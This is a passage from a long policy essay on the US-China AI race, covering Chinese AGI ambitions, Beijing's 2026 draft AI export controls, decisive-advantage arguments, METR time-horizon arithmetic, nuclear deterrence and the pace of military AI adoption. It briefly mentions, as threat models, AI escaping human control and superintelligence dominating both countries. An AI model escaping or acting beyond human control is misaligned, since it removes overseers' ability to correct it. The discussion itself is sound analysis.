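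Several of these writers want more cooperation between the two countries, and their case is stronger if China isn't racing. Chan's agreement is probably better evidence, because he gains little by making Beijing look harmless. He told the same committee that the United States should keep its cutting-edge chips out of China and preserve its lead in frontier models.

But their case may describe what China can do more than what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lu that betting everything on compute would make no sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money. Chan also attributes the Chinese approach partly to shortages. If shortages explain most of it, Beijing's restraint could end once China gets more advanced chips, and supporters of export controls could fairly claim some credit for the restraint.

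### Signs that it is racing, or may soon be

Chinese AI companies talk openly about AGI. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal, and executives at Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want it too. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building it. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human help.

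Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers believe, and he admits that this makes him an outlier. He says the labs see themselves as "fast followers" that can let American companies solve the hard problems of safety and security and then build on the results. A fast follower tries to stay close behind the leader without expecting to be first. Such a company would also be hard to slow down through an agreement, because its plan depends on someone else going ahead.

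Some Chinese scientists also argue that true AGI must have a body and learn from the physical world. They include Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly through robotics, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. She warns that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building. If Zhu and Yao are right, Beijing's spending on robots is also spending on AGI, and a count of chips in data centres would not measure it.

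The government doesn't necessarily want what companies want. The boldest claim about its aims comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank generally wary of the Chinese Communist Party. The paper argues that the Party wants both breakthroughs at the frontier, so that China controls its own general intelligence, and diffusion of AI through the economy. On this account the goals support each other, so evidence of interest in diffusion doesn't show a lack of interest in AGI. Its evidence includes a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and AI Plus, which the foundation reads as linking frontier models to industrial upgrading and to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

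Lu and the Jamestown Foundation draw opposite conclusions from AI Plus. The programme doesn't mention AGI, so the foundation has to treat support for frontier models as support for AGI. That inference is weak, because a government that only wanted better factories would also want good models. Still, the foundation is right that China can pursue both frontier work and diffusion.

The state's chip programme is the most expensive evidence that China is racing, but it is hard to interpret. In 2014, long before anyone in government was discussing AGI, China set out to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. According to Chan, two rounds of American restrictions then sent "shockwaves" through the Party and the state and put self-sufficiency at the top of the agenda. Several Chinese makers of chip equipment now get government support. A country racing to AGI would do all this,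 but so would one that wanted a supply of chips that no foreign government could cut off, for use in phones, cars and missiles.

China could also be hiding an AGI project. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* concluded that China was pushing toward AGI and that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow the work in enough detail. Its researchers were seeking a sponsor for a permanent monitoring effort, so they had a reason to stress the gap. The possibility of secrecy is a weak argument by itself, because it treats a lack of evidence as support. It is also much easier to hide a data centre's purpose than its chips and electricity use.

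*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 study by the think tank CNAS, uses four "lenses", or interpretations of what is happening in China, to examine whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. It describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four, in which AGI is becoming a higher policy priority. But AGI isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and it might never be.

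This conclusion seems about right on the public evidence, and it fits both Chorzempa's account of the labs and Sheehan's account of officials. The study assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, so it doesn't show when AGI might arrive. CNAS still urges Washington to keep American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

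### The October 2026 draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of AI technology. The draft adds 40 technologies to a catalogue China has kept since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biomedicine. In a statement carried in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said 14 of the 40 would be banned from export. The other 26 would be restricted, and exporters would need a licence for these.

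The banned AI technologies include systems that generate and mutate malicious code on their own. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists as banned the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical information networks or core government work. The restricted technologies include voiceprint recognition, AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and designs for AI chips that stack or closely pack their components.

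The important question for most Chinese developers is how the rules would treat their foreign business. The ministry explained in Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026) that its test is whether restricted technology actually moves from China to another country.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
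| Installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Releases restricted AI technology as open source | Can get an automatic licence |
| Shares technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export more or less as soon as it files. The ministries set a November 15 deadline for public comments. Until the final rules take effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

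The draft is milder than some developers may have feared. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Trivium China, a China policy consultancy, said at the time that Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, among other things. In October, Beijing left ordinary foreign sales alone and kept open-source releases easy.

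The draft looks more like the work of officials who want foreigners to use Chinese models and worry about cyberattacks than of officials who expect AGI to decide the future. A government with that expectation would be unlikely to give automatic licences to companies that publish their best models. But under the licensing system, companies will have to tell the government what they are about to release, and officials could later stop issuing licences automatically if they came to see a model as too valuable to share.

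### How China sees American policy

The commerce ministry says the controls follow international practice, since every major economy restricts exports of sensitive technology to some degree, and that they aren't aimed at any country. Scholars quoted in the *Global Times* are blunter. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, accuses "certain countries" of restricting China's research while forcing it to hand over technology. Cui argues that the catalogue helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances. American companies make much the same complaint about distillation.

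Chinese scholars of international relations often see American policy as an organised pursuit of AGI. Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, presents Trump's 2019 executive order as part of a strategy, also pursued under Obama, to lead in AGI. He also treats Stargate, a huge private data-centre project, as the cornerstone of Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. This makes Washington look far more consistent than it was. AGI was a fringe subject there in 2019, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate a week after Biden signed his order, when Trump was already president. Americans who see a single Chinese master plan may be making a similar mistake.

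Some Chinese scholars focus less on the rivalry. A Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues opens with Xiao Qian's argument that AI safety is where cooperation still matters, though it also includes Lu Chuanying's comparison of the two countries' "divergent paths" to AGI.

There is little direct evidence that American talk of an AI race has changed what China does. The best example is an anecdote from an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks was there when Trump's AI Action Plan came out, which opened by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is believable, since a call for caution is easier to dismiss when the other side has announced that it intends to dominate. But it doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

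American actions have had clearer effects, especially the restrictions that sped up China's drive to make its own chips. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore reasonable, but softer language from Washington probably wouldn't reassure Beijing much while the chip controls stayed in place and American models kept getting better at breaking into computers.

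### What evidence would settle the question?

Much of the usual evidence doesn't show whether China's government sees itself in the same race. Founders' speeches reveal their companies' aims, not the government's, and a big chip industry would be useful under almost any Chinese strategy. Officials may be silent about AGI because the government isn't interested or because it is keeping its interest quiet.

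It would be much more telling if Beijing took scarce chips from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and gave them to a single lab for one enormous training run. That would sacrifice the wide adoption that AI Plus exists to promote, and Beijing would have little reason to accept this for slightly better factory software. The companies' customers would probably notice the shortage. CNAS wants Washington to build a technically sophisticated system for tracking the inputs to AGI, which could also help detect such a shift.

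Beijing's decision to make companies ask permission before buying Nvidia's H200 is probably the best single piece of evidence that Chinese leaders don't share the belief in a short race to AGI. Chinese labs were short of compute, and a government that believed AGI was two years away and would decide everything should have bought every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about protecting its own chipmakers, which makes sense for a contest it expects to last for decades.

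Beijing's restraint so far doesn't show what it will do once Huawei and other Chinese firms can supply enough good chips. If the extra compute goes mostly to running cheap models for factories and phones, Sheehan and Chan will have been right about what Beijing wants. If the state directs it to ever larger training runs and stops allowing the resulting models to be released, the earlier restraint will look more like the result of a chip shortage. Labs might close their models just to make money, as American companies do, so a government refusal to allow release would be stronger evidence of Beijing's aims than a company's own decision.

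## Would the first country to build superintelligence dominate the other?

If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else, Beijing made a terrible mistake when it hindered its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If a country can come second without losing much, Beijing was only protecting an industry. American chip policy also depends on which of these is true.

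What the winner would gain is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* gives his definition as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the research group IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way against any rival but might suffer heavy losses, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would suffer almost none. The difference matters when the rival has nuclear weapons, because a government that was sure of defeating China probably wouldn't try if it thought it might lose several cities.

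### From faster research to permanent rule

The most explicit case that the first country would dominate is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, who later started a fund that invests in AI, starts with AI that can do an AI researcher's work. A developer could run huge numbers of copies to build a better model, which would then do the research even faster. He calls this an intelligence explosion. The country that had it would soon have billions of automated scientists and engineers, which it could set to work on weapons.

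Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what better technology can do. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and about as large as the American-led coalition facing it. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks that with automated research, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a few months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time.

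Wealth would follow as robots took over physical work. The leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The advantage could then become permanent. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and revolts, but a robotic army and police force could be programmed to obey one person. Aschenbrenner fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use this power to make its rule unshakeable. He wants America to win and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses.

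The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a lead in AI research begins as a set of designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the United States and China.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder plan that he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with a widening circle of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its isolated rivals would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", with democracies in the position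 they held when the Soviet Union fell. The plan depends on the coalition turning a first, possibly temporary advantage into a lasting one, rather than on a single sudden victory.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote more bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one country's military controlled what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and nobody else had anything like it, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, but he also worried that democratic governments might turn such tools on their own citizens, and he listed AI companies as a risk.

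### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028, when it expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In the scenario it wants, Washington has stopped Chinese labs from smuggling chips, renting restricted chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. If an American lab makes a leap in AI capability in 2028, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies, and the United States has more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

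In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba build many data centres in poorer countries to run cheap, slightly worse models.

Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and more government help selling American AI abroad. When Amodei's January essay appeared, The Decoder reported that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir.

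The case for a 12 to 24 month lead rests on compute. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close mainly by getting around export controls. If the loopholes were closed, they would have to train on chips they could make or legally buy. The shortage would also slow their search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test ideas. As models do more of the research, a lab with more compute could run more of them, and its lead would grow. This reasoning explains why a lead might widen, but Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months.

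Anthropic's two scenarios suggest that having the best model does not decide everything. In the bad one, American models are still slightly better, but the balance of power moves towards China because China uses its models more effectively. In the good one, China remains a power that Washington has to negotiate with. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. This is a much more modest position than Aschenbrenner's or the one in its chief executive's comparison with mice.

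### What a lead of 6 or 24 months amounts to

If some measure of AI ability doubles every d months, a lead of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). A lead of one doubling time, for example, means a twofold advantage on that measure.

The best-known measure of this kind is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model has about a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the human time for each task and fits a curve relating it to the model's chance of success. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. By October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate of the doubling time for the years after 2023 was about 4.2 months (129 days), with a plausible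 range of 104 to 158 days.

| Doubling time | Factor from a 6-month lead | Factor from a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 104 days | 3.4 | 130 |
| 129 days | 2.7 | 51 |
| 158 days | 2.2 | 25 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 11 |

On the central estimate, increasing the lead from 6 months to 24 raises the factor from less than 3 to about 50. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which was inspired by METR's work and applies a similar method to other tasks, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months and factors of 2.4 and 32 for the same two leads. If the trend holds, Anthropic has good reason to care about the difference between a lead of a few months and one of two years.

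But a country with models 51 times ahead on this measure wouldn't be 51 times as powerful. The measure is based on the length of tasks, mostly in software, and an army whose main problem is a shortage of shells gains little from an AI that can work alone for a month. The factor also doesn't show whether the rival's models are already good enough for important uses. A model two years behind the frontier might still be able to guide a drone or hack a power company.

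Time-horizon estimates are shaky for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does not take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, for much the same reasons. METR has no time horizons for the newest frontier models.

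### Does a small lead grow?

A small lead does not grow if both countries' models improve at the same steady rate. If each country doubles its models' ability every 4.2 months and one is 6 months ahead, the leader's models stay 2.7 times as capable as the follower's. The gap widens only if AI speeds up the leader's research before it speeds up the follower's.

If automated research halves the leader's doubling time, a rival that gets the same boost 6 months later stays 6 months behind, but that gap is now a factor of 7. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive. If the rival never gets the boost, then after a year it is behind by a factor of 19 and needs 18 months at its old pace to reach where the leader is by then. So it matters a great deal whether the rival can obtain the automated researchers too, and has enough chips to run them.

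There is good evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, say the use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle. METR's shorter doubling time fits this account, though developers were also spending far more on chips.

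But writing code is only part of research. If programming took up 60 percent of a research project and AI made it ten times faster, the whole project would go only about 2.2 times faster, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. A full intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up nearly everything, including deciding which experiments are worth running. Many specialists think something like this could happen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

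A lead could also grow through ordinary business. In RAND's model of AGI competition between a leader and a follower, better technology attracts more users, the developer learns from them, and the profits pay for more hardware. Rich customers and cheap capital could therefore matter even if AI never fully automated its own development.

Theft and imitation make dominance less likely. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American labs greatly improve their security, and he thinks someone could explain the important ones in an hour-long call. Stealing the weights would help China even more, because it could then run the automated researcher itself. A chapter in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years from reliably keeping out skilled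 state hackers. The chapter predicts that other countries will remain close behind America, limited mainly by the compute they have for adapting and running models.

Followers have also caught up quickly without stealing everything. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that is generally hawkish on China, argues that neither country is likely to pull far ahead. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he writes that Chinese labs usually trail American ones by months and spend much less. He points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, makes the same comparison. He thinks Chinese labs could probably build superintelligence soon after American labs did, so an American lead would have to be decisive almost at once.

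The best argument against the idea that fast imitation will prevent dominance, made by Delaney, is that a thief gets the model without the data centres. With a tenth of the compute, a country could run the same artificial researcher but only a tenth as many copies, and it would probably fall behind again. This is a fair reason to think that chips could protect a lead better than secrecy does. But the lead would then be one of scale, and the rival would not be defenceless because both countries would have superintelligence.

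### Nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that even superintelligence probably wouldn't allow a country to conquer or bully a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, he says, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7 percent of America's population, and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, but the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. An AI boom would make America richer without changing this.

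Fearon compares old conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore beat a side with a better army.

To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

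A cyberattack on the rival's command system might reduce the number of strikes needed. Fearon replies that governments can cut these systems off from outside networks and use printed code tables, and that a disabled system can be repaired unless the attacker follows up with force or overthrows the government. A rival could overwhelm missile defences with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also hide bombs on the seabed or smuggle them into the other country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

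Aschenbrenner, unlike Fearon, concluded that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Superintelligence might also, he says, invent methods nobody has thought of. Fearon accepts that some abilities, such as near-universal mind control, would defeat his argument. But he objects that if people may assume AGI can do anything physics permits, no policy could protect against it and there is little left to discuss. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Aschenbrenner could be right but that nuclear arsenals may prove quite resistant.

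Much depends on timing. A frightened China could build more launchers and decoys, though Fearon admits that how quickly it did so would depend on politics and organisation, and that the resulting arms race would create new dangers. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months might not leave enough time. But the attacker would be in a hurry too. Faster research would give it designs sooner, but it would still have to manufacture the sensors, drones and interceptors and get them into place without alarming a country that could still fire its missiles. Fearon's argument is stronger unless the leader can disarm its rival mostly with software.

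His argument is narrower than it might seem. Nuclear threats are believable when a government is defending its survival, but much less so when it is defending market share. Fearon grants that better targeting could help the first country with AGI seize territory in some places, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also grants that one-sided cyber superiority could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether such superiority is realistic. Amodei's entente doesn't involve invading anyone. China could keep its government and its missiles and still lose much of its influence abroad, which Beijing would see as a loss even though it would fall well short of "complete world domination".

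### Would the leader's values spread?

Anthropic gives another reason for wanting democracies to lead, arguing that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and so affect whose security and interests it serves. Autocrats have always needed people to watch and punish others, and powerful AI could do this work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

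Drexel agrees that developers can build values into AI, and that Beijing requires its models to uphold "core socialist values", but he argues that an American lead won't spread American values by itself. He notes that American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, yet China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accuses Anthropic of offering a false choice between its own preferred policy and authoritarian rule. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he writes that it is a "big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He also doubts that anyone can divide AI neatly into American and Chinese systems. The American company Perplexity has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi and a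 version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained by Perplexity to remove the censorship.

More than two futures are possible. Both countries could have superintelligence within months of each other, or America could have the best models while China has the most useful robots. Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical and says it wrote them to illustrate the effects of policy. But by leaving out intermediate outcomes, it makes tighter export controls look like the only alternative to disaster, and readers can't judge how much those controls would help in a less extreme world.

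Ding is less convincing on speed. He observes that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now says 2028. He also says he has heard since 2017 that AGI was two years away. But a forecast that slips by a year or so is still compatible with very fast progress, and METR's figures show that progress has sped up. Ding also argues that past general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies, a pattern he has written a book about. He allows that AI improving itself could break the pattern, but answers with a single example: three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor output. One of his readers fairly complained that he hadn't taken seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time, on which Aschenbrenner's whole argument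 depends.

### How AGI could change the balance of power

The August 2026 study by CNAS names five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- AI that pursues the wrong goals on a large scale or escapes human control
- the political effects that follow from all this disruption

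CNAS concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either country. A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to. The study rests on what CNAS calls "informed speculation", but it assumes that AGI works, so its conclusion does not depend on the technology falling short.

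Growth estimates vary widely with their assumptions. A RAND model running to 2045 suggests that an economy that adopts AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. At that rate, it would take about 19 years to double in size relative to a rival that did not adopt them. Aschenbrenner expects the leader's economy to far outgrow its rivals' within a decade at most, but his forecast depends on robots that build more robots as well as highly capable software.

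Some of CNAS's mechanisms could hurt the country that got there first. Mass unemployment could strain its politics, which is partly why CNAS wants Washington to cushion AGI's effects on society. Loss of control would be much worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself dominate, in which case neither country would. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, rejects Amodei's plan as "fundamentally flawed" even from the standpoint of American security.

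Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that developers could build a superintelligence that stayed under control but would refuse to help disempower other nations. A commenter on that essay, who had looked into the question, put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage below 10 percent even if only one country has superintelligence. Delaney's essay on deterrence gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America builds superintelligence alone. Each figure is one person's judgement. If both are roughly right, Chinese leaders might consider sabotage or even a preventive attack to stop dominance that America probably wouldn't have achieved.

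## How quickly does an AI lead turn into military and economic power?

A better AI model adds to a country's power only when people use it, whether in a missile command, a bank or a shipyard. Anthropic expects this step to take only weeks for some military uses. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who criticised the company's two scenarios for 2028, expects the main effects to take decades. There is some evidence for both views, partly because they concern different uses of AI.

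### Ding's case for decades

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which change many industries and take time to spread through them. Ding thinks the strongest country is the one that gets such a technology into the most workplaces, whereas a common view is that it is the one that dominates the newest and most profitable industry. Rivals can buy or copy an invention fairly quickly, but they have much more trouble copying a large workforce of ordinary engineers who can adapt the invention to a textile mill or an insurance office.

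Factory electrification shows why turning a technological lead into power takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Owners who only swapped the engine for a large electric motor gained little. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners standardise the work and expand the plant. That change required new machine tools and people who understood them. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) date the take-off of American electrification to the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

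Japan is a more recent case. In the 1980s it led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading power. According to a review of the book by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, Ding argues that it didn't because American businesses used computers more widely and had a broad base of software engineers to help them. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. Japan's lead in chips clearly wasn't enough, but the case can't show how much slow adoption held it back, because Japan also had a financial crash and an ageing population.

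Ding applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that, for now, the United States is better placed than China, because its computer scientists and AI specialists are more likely to spread throughout the economy.

### What electricity did for armies

Ding and Dafoe tested the theory on armed forces between the mid-1800s and the First World War. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing of guns. The dreadnought, the dominant battleship of the period, relied on electrical communications and range finders to hit distant targets. Forecasters of the time had instead expected electrical super-weapons. In 1911 one magazine predicted that by 1950 guns and explosives would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

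Electricity also helped armies indirectly, through factories. Electrified mass production let American industry build more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Adoption was slow even where the benefits look obvious now. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Skilled people were also scarce. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

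The countries with strong civilian electrical industries gained most from electricity. Russia's military tried hard to electrify by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising companies, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the First World War cut off its imports of high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Germans knew the Russians' marching orders in detail and took 100,000 prisoners.

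Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, a new weapon of the same period with few other uses, to check whether Russia had failed to electrify its army simply because it was poor and badly run. Russia did much better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and one class of them sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there in all. A country with a weak industrial base could therefore master one weapon even though it couldn't electrify its army.

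Ding and Dafoe infer that AI could reinforce the existing military balance instead of letting a challenger leap ahead. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They admit that this comparison relies on a single case and that some AI systems, unlike electric motors, can act on their own. Dafoe works at Google DeepMind, and Google sells AI to the Pentagon, though a forecast of slow adoption is unlikely to help those sales.

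The submarine comparison is less convincing about speed. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. That is about as long as the 15 years the US Navy took to adopt radio. A single use of electricity could therefore spread about as fast as a narrow weapon, though many uses took decades to accumulate. If AI is similar, a few military uses could matter long before AI has transformed the whole army.

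### "In weeks, not years"

Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new capability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls the model can field that capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies in ChinAI that the company's evidence is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developing and testing weapons now takes weeks. He thinks people have overhyped the AI in the drones used there. Ukraine is also a special case, because its soldiers find out the next day whether a change worked, while a peacetime army has to guess.

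A better argument for speed is that AI can help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI agent can itself read the manual for an old logistics system, write the code that connects it to a new one, clean up the data and answer the staff's questions. Organizations can also receive a new model over the same network as the last one and give it instructions in ordinary language. If agents become good enough at this integration work, they will replace the engineers whose scarcity slows diffusion in Ding's theory.

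Ding responds with the example of OpenAI's attempt to build a product without any handwritten code. The engineers' main job became designing the agents' environments, specifying what to reward and building ways to check the results. He argues that if a team of three had to reorganise that much, a whole army or economy will need a long time. He is right that people have to do the reorganising, and a smarter model doesn't by itself get military commanders to share their data. But changing what engineers do is much quicker than rebuilding every factory, so OpenAI's experience doesn't support a delay of decades.

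The value of a lead in models depends on how long militaries take to adopt them. Suppose America builds a model two years before China, but America's army needs 15 years to adopt it fully and China's needs 12. China then gets the full benefit a year earlier, despite building its model second. If adoption instead takes America three months and China two, America gets the full benefit 23 months earlier. Slow adoption leaves much more room for differences in skill and organisation to wipe out the lead in models.

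Ding makes the related point that the value of export controls depends on how soon AI changes national power. If that happens by 2028, controls that hold China back for a few years could be very valuable, and their long-term drawbacks hardly matter. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own high-end chip industry and rearrange its supply chains so that future controls can't disrupt them. People who agree about how good today's models are could still disagree about the controls if they expect armies and businesses to adopt AI at very different speeds.

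### The Pentagon tries to hurry

On January 9, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sent senior officers and officials an AI strategy memo. In it, he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and called military AI a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth set up seven projects and gave each six months to show something to its first users. Three concern fighting: a competition to find new ways of using AI-enabled weapons ("Swarm Forge"), agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles, and better simulations. Two concern intelligence, including an attempt to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". The last two provide AI tools and agents for the department's everyday work.

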